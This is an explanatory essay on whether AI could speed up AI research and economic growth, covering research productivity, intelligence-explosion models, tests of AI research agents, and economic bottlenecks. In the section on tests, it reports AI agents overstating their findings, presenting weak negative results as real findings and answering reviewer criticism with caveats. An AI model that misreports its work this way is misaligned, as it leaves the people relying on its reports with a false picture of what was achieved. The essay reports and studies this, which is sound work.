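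Faulty growth statistics are unlikely to explain the fall in research productivity. Bui reports Bloom and colleagues' reply that research inputs double every 10 to 15 years, so the hidden growth would have to keep doubling as well. If true productivity growth was 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s, constant research productivity would now require growth of about 35 percent a year. Official figures may well miss a percentage point of growth, but not more than thirty.

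Errors in measuring effort could matter more. Early inventors often worked outside any company's research budget. But even if real effort in the 1930s was five times the recorded figure, it has still grown more than fourfold since. Fort and colleagues also mention a model by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) in which research attracts people who are less and less suited to it. This change in who does research lowers average productivity, but the decline eventually ends. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment accounts for this only as far as pay reflects research talent.

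Institutions may also have become worse at supporting discovery. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may now do more research to defend their market position, and that cuts to publicly funded basic research may have left other researchers less to build on. Bui adds that stricter drug approval would lower measured productivity in medicine. Each of these changes could explain part of the decline, but none explains it equally well for chips, corn and cancer.

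New fields offer the most hope. Park and colleagues cite studies in which young fields such as AI and fetal surgery became more disruptive, and cancer research had a decade of rising returns. But the economy-wide figures already include every field that opened after the 1930s, and those fields were not enough to stop the decline. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has usually outweighed the growing difficulty. The acceleration since the Middle Ages supports that argument, but until recently more people and more wealth also meant more researchers, so the acceleration does not show that each researcher achieved more.

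### Manufactured researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Over a century, that would require about 200 times as many researchers. Countries can train a larger share of their people for research, and China and India have many potential researchers who currently do other work. But a population that stops growing cannot supply such increases indefinitely.

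An AI system that could do a researcher's work would remove this limit, because people could run more copies of it by building computers or improving software. It would also change the burden of knowledge, since each copy of a trained system starts with everything the original learned. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient software. After a decade of such growth, each AI system running today could have more copies than there are people on Earth. They caution that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and that other uses will take some of the supply.

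*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the possible effect of such a surge even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the estimated rate. It assumes that AI research effort first matches human effort and that total effort then grows about fivefold a year for ten years. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, productivity ends up about 50 times higher, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

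Since β is well above λ in this calculation, research would not keep accelerating on its own, and the burst would last only as long as effort kept multiplying. The estimates also come from a period when effort grew by about 4 percent a year, but the calculation applies them to growth of 400 percent a year. At that speed, researchers could duplicate each other's work far more often, and they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes measuring returns to AI research in much the same way, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort.

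## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Vinge expected the first superhuman minds to create better ones. AI companies already do a weaker version of this by using their own systems to help with AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and conducting experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

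Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. These figures measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research, since a company can write ten times as much code without finding a better way to train a model any sooner.

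A software intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating without new hardware, and AI can be useful in research without causing that. The software feedback loop is the first one to watch because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

### The case for an explosion

The research organisation Forethought made the case in two reports in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson started from the point at which AI systems do all AI research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. In the growth equation, r equals λ/β, so the familiar condition for runaway growth is that r is above 1.

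Davidson and Houlden estimated r from computer vision in Forethought's second report. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for several areas of AI, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it for chess programs. Tadepalli (2026) collected the results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
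| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The measure of effort is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in an area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

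Chan and colleagues, who include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over three areas of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to quality raised to the power 0.39. Each doubling of quality makes growth 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long. They set the first doubling at about 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

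| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14 | 32 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16 | 128 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17 | 512 |

After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity less than two months later, but Chan and colleagues accept that it must fail before then because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

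The 17-month figure assumes that AI already does all the research on day one, that data and computing power for experiments never run short, and that the exponents stay the same while software becomes 512 times better. It also assumes that the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to software quality. But the estimates of r measure how efficiently a company can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run one.

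A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the speedup at or below two. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. If λ is still 1 but r is only 1.1, it takes five and a half years, and software has to become a hundred billion times better in that time.

The example may be too slow in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) per day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

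### Cheaper work and new work

Counting researchers in this way assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of computing does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all.

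If AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent and give each ten times as much attention as before. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times as fast, however little computing the automated tasks require. Greater capability alone does not help for long either. When AI learns to do more tasks with the same amount of computing per task, a fixed stock of computers has to be spread across more tasks, and the number of AI researchers stays the same.

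An explosion in this model requires two ratios to exceed 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort
- capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. AI never takes over the last task in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Forethought's condition applies only after full automation, while these two ratios use trends that people can measure now.

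Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45. If σ were zero, they would be about 1.35, so they stay above 1 even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

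The calculation depends on METR's 96 tasks resembling AI research as a whole. If longer tasks in a laboratory also require skills the tests leave out, such as deciding which problem to work on, AI systems with a longer time horizon will automate less of the research than the calculation implies.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, a figure he says is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the combinations. None of the fifth of combinations in which efficiency grew slowest led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth in which it grew fastest did. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than measuring all the other inputs.

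### What one model upgrade is worth

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether the loop is strong enough now, when people still do much of the research. Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

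(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The economists set the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the switch would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

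Nobody has measured the second elasticity directly. As a rough check, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. At the threshold, 16 points would have brought roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high as well, because it concerns the tasks people do and labour is only one input to research.

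So the feedback was too weak to sustain itself over those months, but it may be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points can hide large recent gains. But if research effort is now growing much faster, algorithmic progress must speed up by the same proportion for the first elasticity to stay at 1.

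These findings are compatible with Tadepalli's. His ratios describe where the trends would lead if they continued until people did very little of the research, while the 9 percent figure is for a period when people did most of it.

### Tests of AI researchers

All these models depend on an estimate of how good AI is at research, and by 2026 several groups had tested this directly. Writing code is the easier part to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research taste separately. They define it as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their test covers only the last two.

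Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing the best text to train a small language model on. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and returns the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI research. They gave the same computing time and coding system to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score.

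Of the 20 AI models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way and doubles every 14.6 months. Models have mainly become quicker at reaching results of a given quality.

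Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a newly invented component. The human solutions contained none either, so the test does not show that experts are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

The problems came with a quick and reliable score, a large advantage over ordinary research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, people measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation,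 but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

To test whether AI models could invent a new technique, the research group Epoch AI gave them a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a method the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. The comparison is hard on the models, because people published this method after it had worked, and many researchers who set out to find one like it would also fail. But an AI system that does all AI research would have to produce such methods regularly.

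Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score altogether. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing time to write a paper on each. The original researchers graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

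The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers criticised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In a repeat of one test, GPT-5.6 Sol ran with different surrounding software and failed in nearly all the same ways.

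Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous review would avoid this bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that get in.

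The three tests used different models, but their results fit the differences between the tasks. Models match or beat experts when a reliable score shows which experiment worked, but do poorly when they have to decide what would count as an answer. TasteVal's best model is newer than those in the other two tests, so part of the gap may already have closed.

### Waiting for experiments

Even excellent AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If the stock of chips stays fixed, millions of AI researchers would have to share it.

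The objection is strongest if experiments are informative only when they are nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve. Suppose new software makes training twice as efficient. The leading model then receives twice as much effective training, and experiments on how to improve it need twice as much too, so the chips can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way.

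Nobody knows whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better research might extend that. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive, with estimates ranging from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

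Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. TasteVal measures this. A model that needs half the computing time for a result has in effect twice as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs all research and no money goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of spending still goes to people, the loop fails once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget, as they probably do. Thinking more before each experiment might also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 do this, it became 1.38 times as efficient for about 50 percent more money, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

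Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the results. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes less than three months. If every doubling needed its own three-month run, nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17, and progress would end up 1.5 times as fast as at the start instead of ten times as fast.

The usual reply is that a company can keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and that more efficient training shortens the run needed to reach a given level. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Genewein and colleagues also say it is unknown when such frictions would start to slow AI progress.

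### Disputed numbers and disputed models

Some of these disagreements are about the values of parameters, and better data would narrow them. Forethought, Ho and Whitfill, and Tadepalli differ on how much software improves for a given increase in research. The other parameters in dispute are the value of one model upgrade and how well researchers can substitute for experiments.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. For example, Tadepalli rejects the assumption in Forethought's equation that many mediocre researchers can replace a few excellent ones.

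It is also uncertain whether software can keep improving without more hardware. All the historical estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some advances bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps small models relatively little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, and raising A further adds nothing. If the real process is anything like this, estimates of r from past data are higher than r would be once hardware stopped growing.

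A third concerns the kinds of improvement that AI can find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares improvements to fruit at different heights, and suggests that AI may quickly pick everything within reach and then stall. One of its examples is Muon, a new training procedure that a person contributed in 2024 to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the time by 21 percent. An AI system has made a piece of software for the protein model AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human version, but experts thought its strategy was similar to that of the best humans and only "executed better". We can't tell from a measured value of r, or from how fast models pick the low fruit, whether more capable models will reach higher fruit.

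Gains can also stall because they affect only part of a process. If two steps each use half of the computing power for training, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by slightly less than half. Progress in that step could look explosive while the whole process improved less than twofold. The economists therefore think that short growth spurts are likely, and that AI progress may accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers before it accelerates more broadly.

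AI companies could answer some of these questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how well one makes up for a lack of the other. That would be expensive, so companies could instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

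## Can the rest of science and the economy keep up with faster thinking?

AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, but drug developers have to wait for patients to respond and builders have to wait for concrete to set. In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, the philosopher Max More argued that such delays would keep superhuman minds from transforming the world overnight. Even a mind that was human in quality but much faster would have to wait for experimental results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before reorganising their work enough to improve productivity noticeably. He expected progress to speed up, but as "a Surge, not a Singularity".

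The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In the equations for an ideal circuit driven at its natural frequency, for example, the current grows without limit, but the resistance of real wires keeps it finite. The sources of resistance Benford had in mind for advanced minds were equipment failures, power cuts and hostility from the people left behind, on whom those minds would still depend for physical support.

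Vinge replied that some barriers people consider unchangeable may be misconceptions. He thought it plausible that superhuman minds "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on everyone else. He also expected new technology to become so much better, and so easy to install, that even owners of very expensive old equipment would have to switch.

This answers only part of More's objection. Superhuman minds with their own factories and laboratories could avoid delays that people cause, such as negotiations and retraining, but would still have to wait for a crystal to grow or a disease to progress. Finney and his colleagues on the mailing list also disagreed about the delays that people cause. Finney imagined laboratories producing ideas faster than society could take them in, so that eager adopters pulled away from everyone else, and called this "social shear". Hanson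 answered that people have always had more ideas than they could implement, and that the rate at which they absorb change has long limited growth.

### Five years of thinking and five of waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half of it building, testing and waiting. If machines think 100 times faster, the thinking shrinks from five years to 18 days. The project still takes slightly more than five years, so it goes only about twice as fast. If nine tenths of the project is thinking, the thinking shrinks to 33 days and one year of other work remains, so the project goes about nine times as fast. In general,

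speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

where p is the share of the time spent thinking and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 2 for the first project or 10 for the second.

The formula has a fixed waiting time, but a better thinker might choose the right experiment first and skip several others. If better choices halved the waiting in the first project, it would take about two and a half years, nearly four times as fast. Once thinking takes only days, making it better saves more time than making it faster. Vinge's weak superhumanity is only faster, so bottlenecks limit it more severely than strong superhumanity.

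### Proofs, programs and patients

Mathematics and theoretical computer science consist almost entirely of reasoning, and AI results there came quickly in late 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate answers to many hard problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI appeared the same month. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

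Several of these proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so in this field computers can do both the reasoning and the checking. In other fields, checking may become the slow step. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that is essential human oversight would hold back growth. Some problems also remain hard even with fast reasoning and checking. P versus NP, for example, was still open in early December.

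Software development is also mostly reasoning, but the output of finished programs has grown much less than the output of code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding had become 2.8 times as fast and nothing else had changed, the formula above would put coding at about 36 percent of the original work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This estimate is rough because 180 percent is the highest figure in the study and more code is not the same as faster work.

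In medicine, most of the delay comes after someone has found a promising drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September, the company started a Phase 3 trial of the drug, the large final test before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

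### Tasks that cannot replace one another

A bakery with unlimited flour is still limited by its ovens. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat output as a combination of many tasks, with σ again measuring how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when machines do some tasks infinitely well. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

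Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly because thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into useful work. Economic growth has not accelerated. As fast-improving industries grow more productive, their products become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, as food did. Slow-improving industries then take up a larger share, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

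In the same model, growth can settle at a constant rate while machines take over almost everything, if they take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The steady growth of the last century and a half is therefore compatible with continuous automation.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated what unlimited productivity in part of the economy would be worth. If the tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

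(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, doing all software tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used the same kind of model and found that output could rise 100-fold even if a tenth of all tasks stayed with people. They set σ at 0.5 and assumed that workers and other resources would move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − s). The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption.

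| Share of tasks done infinitely well | No one moves, σ = 0.3 | No one moves, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |

Most of the gap between the two papers comes from how much work AI takes over. The value of σ, which measures how easily one task replaces another, also matters, and nobody has measured it well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those are for how easily machines replace labour in general.

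Infinite productivity is also an exaggeration. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers. A 100-fold rise in output would average at least 30 percent growth a year only if it happened within about 17 years.

Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform whole sectors and greatly raise living standards while cost disease kept growth in total output low. The bottlenecks that slow growth may not slow harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a chain needs all its links to work, so an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

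### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in less than three years. His main argument is that AI could restart Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which the demographic transition broke. If AI systems could do people's jobs, a richer economy would again have more workers, who would produce more ideas.

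Few economists expected this. In a survey that Davidson examined, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the experts were shown only twentieth-century growth rates and were not asked about advanced AI.

The rising difficulty of research would not necessarily stop such a loop. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/β at about 0.32, far too low for research to run away by itself. Doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 25 percent. But if AI could do every job, doubling all the machines and AI workers would double output even with unchanged technology. The additional research would bring the total to 2.5 times. The economy could then more than double its machines and AI workers again, and growth would accelerate. The condition is

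λ/β + d > 1

where doubling the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^d at a given level of technology. If output doubles too, d is 1. If shortages of land or energy pushed d below 0.68, growth would not accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that such shortages would come soon. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and the Earth receives roughly 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. This leaves room for an economy about 100 times larger, even if efficiency doesn't improve.

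They also found that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any technological progress if an AI worker cost less than about $15,000 to build and the economy invested a fifth of its output. By their central estimate, the computing needed to match a human brain would cost the same $15,000 at 2023 prices. A higher estimate of the computing needed was ten times as large, which would have ruled out explosive growth at those prices. They left out the cost of robot bodies. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

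All of this assumes that AI can do nearly every job. Jones and Tonetti simulated automation spreading gradually through production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people kept 5 percent of tasks forever, unlimited productivity in the rest would multiply output by only about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

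The historical pace in these simulations is uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. By their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other forecasts differ even more. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) bases its forecast of at least 30 percent annual growth by 2040 on automation coming sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. At the other extreme, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years.

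### Signs in the economic data

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests of whether growth was about to accelerate. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily computing and other information can replace conventional inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. Because σ is above 1, cheap capital can replace scarce labour. Capital's share of income rises and growth accelerates, even though innovation never speeds up.

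In an economy on this path, productivity should accelerate, and machines and other investment goods should become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate. Capital should also grow faster than output, and its owners should eventually receive nearly all income. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported that American data showed none of the first three trends, though capital's share of income was rising modestly. Four of Nordhaus's six tests went against the model, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

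By late 2026, the evidence on productivity had changed little. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its two-year range of growth rates. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) gave the annual growth rate of total output in that quarter, but consumer spending and the construction of AI facilities both contributed to it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports much of the equipment. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

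Workers' share of income has fallen further, as Nordhaus's model predicts. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share can fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies, and it remains far from zero.

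Weak productivity growth does not rule out a later acceleration, because automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with σ at 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 51 percent increases output by 4 percent, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent quadruples it. Nordhaus's tests could therefore stay negative until shortly before growth took off, so negative results are better evidence that an explosion has not begun than that one will not come.

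### Removing the slow steps

Simulation can replace some building and testing with calculation, which faster machines can speed up. If engineers could do this for four of the five years of building and testing in the ten-year project, nine tenths of the project would be thinking, and faster machines could make it nine times as fast instead of twice. Where people lack the governing equations, AI can sometimes learn to predict results from data. AlphaFold2 does this for protein shapes, but it learned from structures that people had worked out by experiment. Simulation can also help a drug company discard poor candidates before trials begin.

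Running experiments in parallel can shorten some trials. Suppose a trial has to record 300 heart attacks, and a tenth of the patients have one each year. With 1,000 patients it takes about three years, and with 6,000 about six months. But a side effect that takes three years to appear won't show up in a six-month trial, however many patients are enrolled. Parallel work is also wasteful when each experiment depends on the last. If a researcher needs five experiments in a row, and each can have ten results that call for different next steps, running them all at once to cover every possibility would take 11,111 experiments.

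Robots could build laboratories and work in them day and night, giving superhuman minds much of the infrastructure Vinge imagined. Whether economic output could keep up depends on how far physical work can improve. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, AI improves its own thinking without limit, and output also explodes if AI can keep raising the productivity of physical tasks. If natural laws cap that productivity, output need not explode. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a stricter bottleneck, an essential physical task that no amount of computing could automate, which would keep people at work indefinitely.

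The speed at which automation spreads matters, as well as how many tasks it reaches. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which bottlenecks do not prevent a growth singularity if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves with the data automated work produces. In this model, a few sectors can become fully automated early and keep improving on their own data while the rest lag behind, and automating almost every task takes a long time.

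Even slow physical steps could allow very rapid growth by historical standards. If robots and factories took two years to fully copy themselves and had enough materials and energy, their output would grow by 41 percent a year. That is far too slow for Vinge's hard takeoff of less than 100 hours, but it exceeds Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

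## Why can an accelerating trend not simply be extended?

When growth causes further growth, its future depends less on the current pace than on how that pace is changing, which is much harder to measure. People who agree on the historical record can therefore expect very different futures.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a technology takes ten years to double, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 8 years and the third 6.4. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 years, so the blow-up date is 50 years after the start. If the ratio were 1, every doubling would take ten years, and growth would be exponential with no blow-up date.

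| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings, in years | Level after 20 years (start = 1) | All doublings over after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10, 7.5, 5.6 | 5.3 | 40 years |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4 | 4.9 | 50 years |
| 0.85 | 10, 8.5, 7.2 | 4.6 | 67 years |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 4.3 | 100 years |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 4.0 | Never |

In the four accelerating cases, the first three doublings take 23 to 27 years in total, while the end dates fall 40 to 100 years after the start. After 20 years, neighbouring rows differ by 6 to 9 percent, which is a small error for most historical statistics.

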